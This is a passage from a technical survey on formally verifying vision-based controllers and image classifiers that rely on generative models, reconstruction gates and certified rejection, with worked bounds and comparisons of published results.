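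The controller provably keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proofs do not account for pixel error. Katz and colleagues left combining generated variation with pixel noise to future work.

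They measured how closely the generator matched its training images. One generator produced only images between two centreline dashes, and its distances from the training images were clearly larger. For the generator they used, the worst match showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. They also found that codes near the edge of the latent space often produced images with visible flaws, so they narrowed the range of each latent coordinate from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. This made the proof easier and barely changed the measured distances.

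### Tighter proofs about the same kind of surrogate

Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced two sources of looseness in this method. Step 3 combines every state in a cell with every steering angle found for the cell, although a given state may lead to only a few of them. The method also rounds the result up to whole cells after every time step. Cai and colleagues joined the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network to keep track of which angle goes with which state. They then chained two or three time steps together before rounding.

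On the taxiing problem, the set of states the aircraft might occupy in the long run shrank from 661 cells to 240. They also verified an emergency braking system whose generator has 24 times as many outputs. Analysing one step at a time, they could not prove any of the 10,000 starting cells safe. The car moves so little in each step, a twentieth of a second, that rounding alone could put it one cell closer to the obstacle every time, until the analysis predicted a crash. With three steps chained, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 others, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

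The certified set in the braking study is narrow, with four latent coordinates that each run only from −0.01 to 0.01. Cai and colleagues write that certifying wider ranges and more coordinates will need further advances. They also state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, analysed the taxiing system with a controller that acts continuously instead of once a second. In each region of states, they replaced the combined generator and controller with a linear formula and added an error term large enough to cover the difference between the formula and the networks. The error term does not account for differences between the generator's images and the camera's.

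### A theorem that includes the camera

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, put the second gap into their theorem. Write h(s, ω) for the camera image in state s and surroundings ω, where ω covers things like lighting and road texture. Write g(s, z) for the generated image. They assume that

for every s and ω, the minimum over z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ is at most ε

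In words, every real image lies within ε of some image the generator produces for the same true state. Here ε limits the generator's error, not the size of an attacker's perturbation.

The thickened-range result can be applied to a control loop. The verifier starts from a state and computes every state that could follow if the controller received any image in g(s, z) ± ε, for any code z. It then repeats this from all the resulting states. By assumption, the real camera image is always among the images considered, so at every step the real next state is among the states computed. If none of the computed states is unsafe, the real vehicle is safe for as many steps as the verifier computed.

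To cover different starting points, Ma and colleagues drew 2,000 at random and tried to verify each one. With 95% confidence, the share of all starting points that are safe is at least the verified share minus 0.03, so the guarantee is about 97% even if all 2,000 pass. The statistics cover only the starting points, so any claim about the camera depends on the assumption.

The 2025 preprint gives no value for ε and says only that the assumption comes down to having enough training data, a rich enough generator and a long enough latent code. In the conference version, which has the same title, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a test. For eight code lengths from 2 to 64, they searched for the best code for each image in a test set and found that the average MSE fell quickly as the code grew longer. They still give no value for ε. Neither version mentions adding an error to the generated images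 in its account of the verification runs, so it is unclear whether the published safety figures allow for the generator's error.

The assumption is about the largest error over all states and surroundings, which the average error in Ma and colleagues' test doesn't limit. They call the test pessimistic because the search may miss a better code, but this only means that the test may overstate the error on each image. A longer code also makes the fit less informative. With 64 numbers for a 128-pixel image, a generator may approximate many images that no camera would take. In the one experiment with a physical car, they adapted the generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs, which is a small basis for a claim about every possible image.

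### Why a gate cannot check the assumption

A gate could search for a generated image within ε of each camera image as it arrives and hand over control to a backup system if it found none. Finding a match wouldn't confirm the assumption, though, because the assumption refers to the true state, which the gate doesn't know. The gate has to search over states as well as codes, so the match may belong to a different state.

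Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres to the right of the centreline, but a patch of glare makes the image resemble one from 1 metre to the left. The gate finds a generated image for "1 metre left" within ε and accepts the input. The thickened certificate then guarantees a steering angle that the verifier allowed for an aircraft 1 metre to the left. The controller steers right, moving the aircraft farther from the centreline. The result about accepted inputs is still true, but it applies to the wrong state. The same problem occurs in classification when the generated image nearest to a carelessly written 4 is a 9.

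A second sensor could help if it were precise enough to identify the aircraft's true cell. Katz and colleagues' method allows for every combination of a state and a steering angle within a cell, so a match from any state in the true cell would be enough, provided that the proof includes the error ε. But the cells are only about 17 centimetres and half a degree wide, and an aircraft with such a precise second sensor would have little need for the camera. With Cai and colleagues' tighter analysis, even a match in the true cell may not be enough, because the proof relies on each steering angle being paired with its own state.

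A rejection doesn't prove that no match exists either, because the search may have missed one. Rejection is still a sensible reason to switch to a backup.

### Measuring the effect on the whole trajectory

Another approach is to measure how far the generator's errors move the vehicle, without bounding the errors in the image. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model, a network that predicts what a system will observe, that has no latent code and produces exactly one image for each state. Its training penalised differences in both the controller's action and the pixels.

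They ran each system twice from each starting point, once with the simulator's real camera images and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest gap between the two sequences of states over 20 steps. Conformal calibration then gave an upper bound on this gap that holds with 95% probability for a new random start. They enlarged the final set of predicted states by this bound before checking whether the set lay inside the goal.

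The three tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. The last two columns give the share of successful starting cells that the verifier could confirm.

| Task | Gap limit, GAN | Gap limit, world model | Confirmed without the allowance | Confirmed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85.2% | 13.0% |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96.4% | 94.1% |
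| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 92.9% | 64.6% |

The pole must end within 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians) of upright. An allowance of 0.093 on each side takes up almost half of that, which explains the steep fall for CartPole. The GAN's allowance of 1.472 is larger than the whole target, so the verifier could not have confirmed anything.

As with a calibrated threshold, the 95% is an average over random draws, in this case of starting points, and does not protect against an attacker who alters the images. Geng and colleagues divided the CartPole region into 3,600 cells, and the real system could still fail from nearly every point in a few of them.

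A later version of the work, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, leaves this transfer to the real system for future research. On four tasks, its world model had 3.2 to 16.6 times lower image error than a GAN and 1.6 to 16.9 times lower error in the controller's action, and the sets of predicted states were 2.0 to 637 times smaller. On average, 67% to 78% of the remaining looseness in these sets came from the joined world model and controller rather than the equations of motion. An error term for every pixel would add to the looseness from the world model and controller.

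If a world model generates only one image per state, ε must also cover every change in lighting or background, so a sound ε could be large. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) restores the latent code for this reason. In both of its case studies, its model reproduces unseen frames more faithfully than the earlier GANs, with up to 130 times fewer parameters. On a colour version of the benchmark, the verifier reached a verdict on more than 80% of the state space. The guarantee still holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful to the camera and the scene.

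## Guarantees when the classifier reads the reconstruction

If the classifier f reads the reconstruction G(z*) instead of the input x, the certificate applies whenever z* lies in the certified set Z, even if x was attacked. The designer doesn't need a margin. But the certificate covers only G(z*), and users want the right label for x.

### A certified label for the wrong image

Suppose a generator takes a single number z between 0 and 1 as its code, and increasing z gradually closes the top of a handwritten 4 until it becomes a 9. For simplicity, assume the distance between two generated images equals the difference between their codes. The correct label changes from "4" to "9" at z = 0.5, and f labels every generated image correctly. A verifier has proved that f returns "4" for every image generated from a code in Z = [0, 0.45].

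An attacker starts with a 9, the image G(0.52), and changes it by 0.08 into G(0.44). The search finds z* = 0.44 with a reconstruction error of zero. The code is in Z, and f returns "4", as the verifier proved it would, but that label is wrong for the original 9. A person who saw only the altered image might also call it a 4. However, a robustness guarantee is supposed to preserve the original image's label, and the certificate covers only the altered image.

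The check that z* lies in Z didn't stop the attack. Without the attack, the gate would have rejected G(0.52) because 0.52 is outside Z, so the attacker turned a rejection into a wrong answer.

The designer could also certify [0.55, 1] as "9" and accept only codes in one of the two sets. An attacker who starts in the upper set must then move at least 0.10 to reach the lower one, which exceeds a budget of 0.08. But a practical gate also tolerates some reconstruction error. Suppose τ = 0.05 and the attacker changes G(0.56) into G(0.48). If the search returns 0.44 for this image, the error is 0.04, so the gate accepts and the system outputs "4". To rule this out, the designer must know how far apart the reconstructions of a clean input and its altered version can be.

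### The 2τ + ε bound

Ilyas and colleagues derived a limit on this distance in the 2019 version of their work. Let x be a clean input and x′ an altered version, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Suppose the gate accepts both, with codes z and z′. Then each input lies within τ of its own reconstruction, and the triangle inequality gives

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ τ + ε + τ = 2τ + ε

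as long as the gate and the perturbation budget use the same norm. It is therefore enough to prove the following condition on pairs of codes:

for all z and z′ with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2τ + ε, f(G(z)) = f(G(z′))

If this holds, the system gives x and x′ the same label whenever it accepts both.

The derivation uses only the two measured errors, so it holds no matter how poor the search is. Ilyas and colleagues point out that it holds even against an "overpowered adversary" who also controls what the search returns. The attacks on Defense-GAN had to account for random errors in its search, but a proof of the pair condition would cover all of those errors.

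In the line example, 2τ + ε is 0.18, so the 0.10 gap between the two certified sets is too small. With the earlier MNIST threshold of τ = 3.2 and a budget of ε = 1.5, the bound is 7.9, equivalent to turning about 62 pixels from black to white. The threshold contributes 6.4 of that 7.9, so a better generator would help far more than a smaller budget.

An exact search would allow a tighter bound. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, consider a clean image x in the generator's range and a system that always finds the nearest generated image. If a change of size ε turns x into x′, the generated image nearest to x′ is at most ε away, because x is a generated image at that distance. The reconstruction of x′ is therefore within 2ε of x. If the closest generated image with a different label is 2.0 from x, no change smaller than 1.0 can alter the system's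 answer. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that such a system is at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as f is to changes within the range. However, real photographs are rarely in the range, and no practical search is known to be exact.

### Attack and training, but no certificate

Ilyas and colleagues used the bound to set the distance limit in their search for similar generated images with different outputs. The largest difference in output between any two such images is an upper limit on the damage any attacker can do to the system. A gradient search can miss this maximum, so finding no large difference doesn't prove that the system is safe, and they didn't compute a certified upper limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes the work as an attack that broke an earlier defence.

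They also trained on the pairs they found. They started with an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, then alternated one training step on 50 of these pairs with five ordinary rounds of adversarial training, repeating this cycle about ten times. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 89.93% to 96.26% at an L2 budget of 1.5, and from 76.09% to 95.21% at a budget of 2.5.

These are accuracies under one kind of attack, apparently for a classifier that reads the image itself. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, by the triangle inequality, robustness within the range of a good generator implies robustness near real images. But the triangle inequality only limits distances between images, and f can change its label just off the range, as the two-pixel example showed. The argument therefore requires either a margin or a classifier that reads reconstructions.

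For faces, they allowed a squared L2 distance of about 2.46 between the two images, or 1.57 unsquared. Training reduced the share of close pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%. A limit of 1.57 is also very strict for a gate. Even with no perturbation, the gate's threshold could be at most 0.78, and Bora and colleagues' face generator reconstructed real photographs with errors at least ten times that large.

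### Why the pair condition cannot hold everywhere

Better training could not have removed all of the remaining failures, because the pair condition cannot be satisfied on any connected set of codes where f gives more than one label. A set is connected here if a continuous path within the set joins any two of its codes, as in an interval or a box.

To see why, suppose f labels the image of one code "4" and the image of another "9", and a path connects the two codes. Whatever label the image at the midpoint has, at least one half of the path still has different labels at its ends, and that half can be divided again in the same way. If the path is the interval from 0 to 1, the codes at the ends differ by about a millionth after 20 divisions. Because G is continuous, further divisions bring their images as close together as we like, so for any positive value of 2τ + ε, some pair violates the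 condition.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, proved the corresponding result for pixel space, which is that no classifier with more than one label is robust at every possible input, for any ε above zero. Their smallest example is a classifier that takes one number as input and switches label at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so the classifier would pass a robustness test on the training data for any ε below about 0.0054, although it has no robustness at the switching point.

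They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. This conclusion is too strong, because a proof about the ball around 0.7 still holds whatever happens at 0.6946. The result does rule out a guarantee that covers every input for a classifier that always gives an answer.

The argument depends on hard labels. If the system outputs probabilities that change gradually, two very close images can have nearly the same output. Ilyas and colleagues' training moved the face classifier in this direction. Among close pairs, the average KL divergence between outputs fell from 2.47 to 0.08, even though 22% of the pairs were still on different sides of the boundary.

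A designer who needs hard labels can restrict the condition to confident answers. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) defines the smallest confidence level above which no permitted perturbation changes the label. The paper considers perturbations of the input image, but a designer could apply the same idea to generated images and reject any reconstruction that the classifier labels with confidence below that level. The paper also describes a weaker requirement that forbids only certain mistakes. For example, it could forbid labelling a dog as a truck but allow labelling a dog as a cat.

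The system can also refuse to answer near a boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra label, ⊥, for "no reliable answer". Its definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label, unless at least one gets ⊥. A classifier can satisfy this with any number of labels if a strip of ⊥ separates the regions with different labels. A gate already has such a label, because it can reject inputs.

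### A local acceptance test

Applied to reconstructions, this gives a test the gate can run on each input. The gate accepts x′ with code z′ only if

- the reconstruction error ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ is at most τ, and
- a verifier proves that f(G(z)) = f(G(z′)) for every code z with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2τ + ε.

Suppose x′ passes, and the clean input x has a reconstruction G(z) within τ. By the bound, G(z) is within 2τ + ε of G(z′), so it is one of the images the verifier checked. The two reconstructions therefore have the same label. Only x′ has to pass the second part of the test.

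In the line example, the test rejects the attacked image G(0.44), because images of 9s lie within 0.18 of it. An exact reconstruction passes only if its code is below 0.32 or above 0.68. The certificate for [0, 0.45] alone would justify accepting codes only up to 0.27, since every code within 0.18 of an accepted code must be in the certified set.

The designer can shrink the region to check, because the gate has access to x′ and the clean reconstruction lies within τ + ε of it. Checking the codes whose images lie within that distance of x′ is enough. This radius is 0.13 in the line example and 4.7 instead of 7.9 for MNIST. The guarantee stays the same, and the gate accepts more inputs.

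We also can't halve the radius of the check here, although we could in pixel space. Leino and colleagues prove that checking a radius of ε/2 is enough if every answered input has to pass the check. If two answered inputs are at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so all three have the same label. But the midpoint of two generated images is usually a blend that the generator cannot produce. A check on generated images alone would not cover that midpoint, so two separate parts of the generator's range could lie close together with different labels.

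### The clean input must have a good reconstruction

The remaining premise is that the gate would have accepted the clean input x. The gate cannot check this when x′ arrives, because it receives only x′.

Suppose x is a 9 in an unusual style, at distance 0.30 from the nearest generated 9 but only 0.10 from a generated 4. With τ = 0.05, the gate would reject it. An attacker moves it by 0.08 towards the 4, which leaves an error of 0.02. Every generated 9 is still at least 0.22 away from the altered image, so the check finds only 4s within 0.13. The gate accepts, and the system returns "4".

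The premise can be slightly weaker than acceptance. It is enough that some code the gate is allowed to use generates an image within τ of x, and that f labels this image correctly. The verifier's check includes that code even if the gate's own search would miss it. A designer can confirm the premise for a particular test image by finding one such code.

For new images, the designer can only estimate how often the premise holds. If conformal calibration sets the rejection rate for clean inputs at 1%, then on average at least 99% of images drawn at random have an acceptable reconstruction, whatever an attacker does to them afterwards. Some of these reconstructions may still have the wrong label. An attacker who can choose which images to alter can target the 1% that the generator reproduces badly.

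### How much the test rejects

Fawzi and colleagues also proved a result that shows how many generated images such a test must reject. Suppose the codes come from a bell curve in each coordinate, and a change of one unit in the code changes the image by at most L. If f divides the generated images evenly between two labels, the share of images that lie within a distance r of a generated image with the other label is at least

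2Φ(r/L) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below t. This share is 38% when r is half of L, 68% when r equals L, and 95% when r is twice L. With r = τ + ε, the test must reject at least this share of the generator's own images, however the designer trains f. Real images may be farther from the boundary than random generated ones, so their rejection rate could be lower.

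This test therefore works poorly with a generator that turns one class smoothly into another. The gate requires an image distribution made of separate pieces. Fawzi and colleagues note that their smoothness assumption allows such distributions. One way to get separate pieces is to train a separate generator for each class, as in the definition of global robustness in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). The codes then no longer form one connected set, although images from two generators can still be close to each other.

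A designer with a single generator can instead leave gaps between the certified sets. If a verifier proves once, before deployment, that images from sets with different labels are always more than 2τ + ε apart, the gate only has to check which set z* is in. This adds almost no computation per input, but the gate rejects every input whose code falls in a gap. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) describes a similar construction for classifiers built from decision trees, which computes a region where the classifier is provably stable and refuses to answer outside it.

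### The cost of a proof

The local test has to rule out every code with a different label whose image is too close, whereas a plain gate needs only one good code. The codes to rule out include ones far from z′, because the range can fold back on itself, so that distant codes produce nearly the same image.

For each input it accepts, the local test has to decide whether such a code exists. That decision includes the problem that Duman Keles and Hegde showed to be exponentially hard in the worst case.

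*Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) describes an exact method for a related problem. It gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't, which turns the network into linear constraints. An optimiser then searches over two copies of the network at once. In one version, it looks for two inputs that give the same output in one network but different outputs in another. This becomes the pair condition if the first network is the generator, the second is the generator joined to f, and "the same" is replaced by "within 2τ + ε". The local test needs only one copy because one image is fixed. But one of the paper's demonstrations uses a network with 20 hidden neurons, while ApproxLine's decoder and detector had nearly 100,000.

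For very short codes, the gate could use a grid. In DFV's experiment, for example, the code has two numbers, each between −3 and 3, so the square of possible codes can be divided into 3,600 cells of side 0.1. Before deployment, a verifier tries to certify one label for each cell, and the designer stores the image generated from the cell's centre. When an input arrives, the gate computes its distance to the centre image of every cell that lacks a certificate for the proposed label. Other images from the same cell may be closer to the input, but by at most 0.05 × L, because no coordinate of a code is more than 0.05 from the cell's centre. Here L is an upper bound on how much the image changes when each coordinate of the code moves by at most one unit. The input passes if every distance still exceeds τ + ε after subtracting 0.05 × L, which proves that any generated image within τ + ε of the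 input comes from a cell certified for the proposed label.

The grid method needs a certified value for L. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) computes such values for VAE and GAN generators trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the grid soon becomes impossibly large as the code gets longer. With 20 numbers in the code, the same spacing gives about 4 × 10³⁵ cells. A shortcut for long codes would need a proof that distant codes never give similar images. The paper's method doesn't provide one, since it only bounds how far the image moves when the code moves.

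Better generators can also be harder to verify. Mirman and colleagues observed that a line between two codes breaks into more pieces when the generative model is better, and each piece adds computation for the verifier. A better generator reduces τ and so shrinks the region to check, but each part of that region may take longer to verify.

### The closest existing system

No published system appears to run the local acceptance test with proofs. The closest is Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a digit classifier introduced in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) and built from ten VAEs, one for each digit. Schott, Rauber and colleagues argued that in Defense-GAN and similar defences, the classifier reading the reconstruction is as vulnerable as before, so ABS has no separate classifier. It searches each VAE for the code that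 best explains the input by trying 8,000 random codes and then improving the best one with 50 gradient steps. It returns the digit whose VAE gives the best score.

The score depends mainly on the distance between the input and the reconstruction. Leave out its other term, which penalises unusual codes, and suppose the input is at distance d₄ from the nearest image of the "4" decoder and d₉ from that of the "9" decoder. A change of size ε can raise d₄ by at most ε and lower d₉ by at most ε. The answer therefore stays "4" as long as

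ε < (d₉ − d₄) / 2

With d₄ = 1 and d₉ = 5, this gives a radius of 2. Schott and colleagues used the full score and reported a mean L2 radius of 0.690 on the MNIST test images and a clean accuracy of 99%. The best attacks they tried needed a median change of 2.3.

The same distances would be enough for the local test. A gate could return "4" only if the "4" decoder's nearest image is within τ of the input and every other decoder's nearest image is more than τ + ε away.

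The radius is an estimate, however, because the formula requires the true minimum distance for every other digit, and the search can overstate that distance but not understate it. If the search finds d₉ = 5 but some code gives a 9 at distance 3, the true radius is 1 instead of 2. A missed code can therefore produce a false guarantee. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the search finds the minimum. They argue that it is reliable because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions, and ten runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same mean. This agreement is good evidence, but all ten runs could have missed the same code.

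*A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) proves that gradient descent finds the best code for an image the generator can produce exactly, provided that the size of the gradient at every step is at least a fixed multiple of the distance to that code. Checking this condition requires knowing the code in advance. The result doesn't apply to the other digits' decoders, because they can't produce the input exactly.

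ABS also didn't extend easily beyond digits, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) also classifies with a generative model, but uses a diffusion model instead of VAEs. It proves a limit on how quickly the classifier's output can change and combines the classifier with randomised smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of the input, to obtain certified radii. These radii don't depend on finding the best code, but they apply only to the diffusion classifier, not to a separate classifier f behind a gate.

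## Proving what the gate does to perturbed inputs

The guarantees so far start from generated images and extend to real ones. A designer can also start from a real image x with a known label y and treat the gate and the classifier as one system. The designer then tries to prove that no permitted change to x produces an input that the gate accepts and the classifier gives a label other than y.

### Rejected or correct

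The property to prove is

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the system rejects x′ or labels it y

A gate that rejects everything satisfies this property for every image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) therefore also requires the system to accept x itself and label it correctly. Even then, an attacker may be able to force a rejection with a tiny change to x, because the property limits wrong labels but not rejections of perturbed inputs.

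To rule out forced rejections, a verifier would have to prove that the reconstruction error stays below the threshold. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) describes such proofs for a VAE trained on MNIST, but they cover bounded changes to the latent code, not to the pixels. Each proof took up to seven hours on one graphics processor.

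### How a verifier handles the "or"

An autoencoder gate computes its reconstruction in one pass, so the gate and the classifier together form a single feed-forward network. For each wrong label k, this network can output two numbers:

lead(x′) = the score for y minus the score for k

excess(x′) = ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖ − τ

The gate rejects x′ when the excess is positive. The property therefore holds if, for every wrong label k and every permitted x′, at least one of the two numbers is positive. The method works the same way whether f takes x′ or the reconstruction as input. ReLU layers can compute the L1 error, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). For the L2 error, the verifier must also be able to bound squares.

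Bounding the lead and the excess separately often fails to prove the property, even when it holds. Suppose the attacker controls one number t between −1 and 1, the lead is 0.5 − t, and the excess is t − 0.2. The lead can fall to −0.5 and the excess to −1.2, so neither is always positive. But their sum is always 0.3, so at least one of them is positive for every t, and the property holds.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, use a general form of this argument. For any weight η between 0 and 1,

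max(lead, excess) ≥ η · lead + (1 − η) · excess

The verifier searches for a weight that makes the right-hand side provably positive for every permitted x′. It forms the weighted sum inside the last layer, before computing that layer's bounds, so opposite effects of the same hidden unit can cancel, as t does in the example. Each wrong label can have its own weight. If the gate has several detectors, as MagNet's does, each detector adds a term to the sum, and the weights must still total 1.

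A single weight η does not always work for all permitted inputs. If the lead and excess are 1 and −1 at one input, and −1 and 1 at another, η must be above 0.5 for the first and below 0.5 for the second. A verifier can still succeed by splitting the permitted inputs into smaller sets and choosing a weight for each.

A designer could instead add a layer that outputs the larger of the numbers, but every extra layer loosens the bounds. Baharlouei and colleagues ran a small test with 400 data points and two reject outputs. They failed to verify 13 points with the weights and 21 with an extra layer.

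The excess may also be hard to bound. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9, the attacker can change it by up to 0.05, and the verifier can prove only that the autoencoder's output for that pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The error in that pixel is then at least 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. If the verifier can prove only that the output lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the lower bound is zero. Proving rejection therefore requires tight bounds on the autoencoder's output.

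### Certified accuracy with and without rejection

In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) gave the classifier an extra output for rejection. The system rejects an image if this output scores higher than every ordinary label. In the proof, the reject score's lead over the wrong label replaces the excess. They trained the network with simple interval bounds so that the property would be easy to prove afterwards.

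Baharlouei and colleagues extended the design to several reject outputs. Without an extra training penalty, many of these outputs learned to catch the same attacks, and ten outputs worked worse than one. The penalty forces the network to use all the reject outputs.

The table shows their comparison on CIFAR-10, with L∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. "Certified" is the share of test images for which a verifier proved that every change within the budget results in the right label or, if the system can reject inputs, a rejection. IBP and CROWN-IBP are two training methods based on interval bounds.

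| System | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection, IBP | 49.5% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| No rejection, CROWN-IBP | 46.0% | 33.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| One reject output | 44.4% | 36.4% | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Several reject outputs | 43.3% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Several, tighter verifier | 43.3% | 42.5% | 33.8% | 37.2% |

Rejection raised the certified share by a few points at the smaller budget and by about ten at the larger one. The last row uses β-CROWN, a tighter verifier that might also have raised the figures for the systems without rejection.

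The certified figures in the last two rows at 16/255 are higher than the clean accuracy. This is possible because a rejected clean image counts as an error in the clean column but can count as a success in the certified one. In the last row, at least 3.4% of the test images must be certified even though the system doesn't label them correctly when they are unaltered. Under Tramèr's stricter definition, the certified share could not exceed 33.8%, so the table somewhat overstates the benefit of rejection.

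### One labelled image at a time

Each of these proofs covers only the inputs within ε of one test image. A certified share of 38.6% on 10,000 test images is a good estimate of how often the property would hold for new images from the same source, but we can't use it to identify which ones. When an altered image arrives, the gate has neither the original x nor its label, and a new photograph will almost never lie within 8/255 of a test image in every colour value.

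These proofs also don't use a latent-space certificate. The proof around x would hold even if nobody had verified f on the decoder's images, and it adds nothing to the certified set Z. So it doesn't by itself extend a certificate over Z to inputs the designer has not yet seen.

Like the local acceptance test for reconstructions, the proof can run on each arriving input x′ without a known label. The verifier tries to prove that, for each input within ε of x′, the system either rejects it or gives it the same label as x′. If the proof succeeds and the system would have accepted the original x, it would have given x that same label, though the label may be wrong.

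### Certified rejection of foreign images

The only acceptable response to an image that belongs to no class, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier, is to reject it. Out-of-distribution detectors try to recognise such images, often by rejecting inputs when the classifier's confidence (the probability it assigns to its top label) is low. But an attacker can alter such an image to raise that confidence.

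In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained classifiers, called GOOD, whose confidence provably stays low on many out-of-distribution images, even when those images are slightly perturbed. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, their CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence cannot exceed 22.7% if an attacker changes each colour value by at most 0.01.

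Performance was measured as the share of all pairs of one genuine and one foreign image in which the genuine image has the higher confidence. The guaranteed version uses the highest confidence that the verifier cannot rule out for the foreign image. With SVHN house-number photographs as the genuine images and CIFAR-100 photographs as the foreign ones, the guaranteed share was 97.3% at a perturbation budget of 0.03. Accuracy on the house numbers was 96.3%, slightly above that of an ordinary classifier. For MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3, the guaranteed share was 78.0% against clothing images but only 3.3% against handwritten letters, which look much more like digits.

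ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) introduced in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moves the proof to a small separate network. This network estimates the probability p that an image is genuine. The final probabilities mix the main classifier's answer, with weight p, and a uniform guess over the K labels, with weight 1 − p. The confidence is therefore at most

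p · (K − 1)/K + 1/K

whatever the main classifier does. With ten labels and a proof that p stays below 0.2, the confidence stays below 0.28. The verifier never has to analyse the main classifier, which can be any network. ProoD kept 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary classifier, with a guaranteed share of 53.3% against house numbers.

These shares don't provide the guarantee a gate needs, because a gate has to work at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that, at the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images, no method at the time, including their own, gave a useful bound on how many altered foreign images would pass. They also left out attacks on genuine images, so they didn't prove the "rejected or correct" property for ProoD.

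Some recent detectors rely on tests instead of proofs. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, which scores many noisy copies of an image, takes the median, and gives a bonus to images whose scores vary little. Under attack, ROSS does up to 40 points better than earlier detectors on the same pairwise measure. Some of these attacks make genuine images look foreign, so the results are relevant to forced rejections. Stoica and colleagues describe the median's resistance to attack as empirical.

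### Why search-based gates are harder

In principle, a verifier could also treat Defense-GAN's search as one very deep network. With 200 steps from each of ten starts, the search takes 2,000 gradient steps, and each step runs the generator forwards and then backwards. If each step widened the verifier's bounds by only 5%, they would be about 17,000 times wider after 200 steps. The starts are also random, so the proof must cover every possible start or give only a probability, unless the designer fixes the starts in advance, which makes the gate an ordinary function of its input.

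The verifier can avoid analysing the search by proving a stronger statement:

for every x′ within ε of x and every code z the gate may use, ‖x′ − G(z)‖ > τ or f(x′) = y

If this holds and the gate accepts x′ with code z*, then the reconstruction error for z* is at most τ, so f(x′) = y. If f takes the reconstruction as input instead, the statement becomes that f(G(z)) = y for every code z whose image G(z) lies within τ + ε of x. This is the local acceptance test from the previous section, applied around the clean image.

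Proving a rejection is difficult because it requires a lower bound on the distance from x′ to the generator's entire range, including images the search would never find. If the verifier considers all codes together, nearly every pixel can take nearly any value, so the lower bound is zero. Dividing the set of codes into small regions gives better bounds, but like the grid in the previous section, this is practical only for very short codes.

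For many images, the gate would not help even a perfect verifier. A change of size ε raises the distance from the range by at most ε, so if x has a reconstruction within τ − ε, every permitted x′ has one within τ. The verifier then cannot assume that the gate will reject any x′, so f must be right on the whole ball. With the earlier MNIST figures of τ = 3.2 and ε = 1.5, this applies to every digit with a reconstruction error of 1.7 or less.

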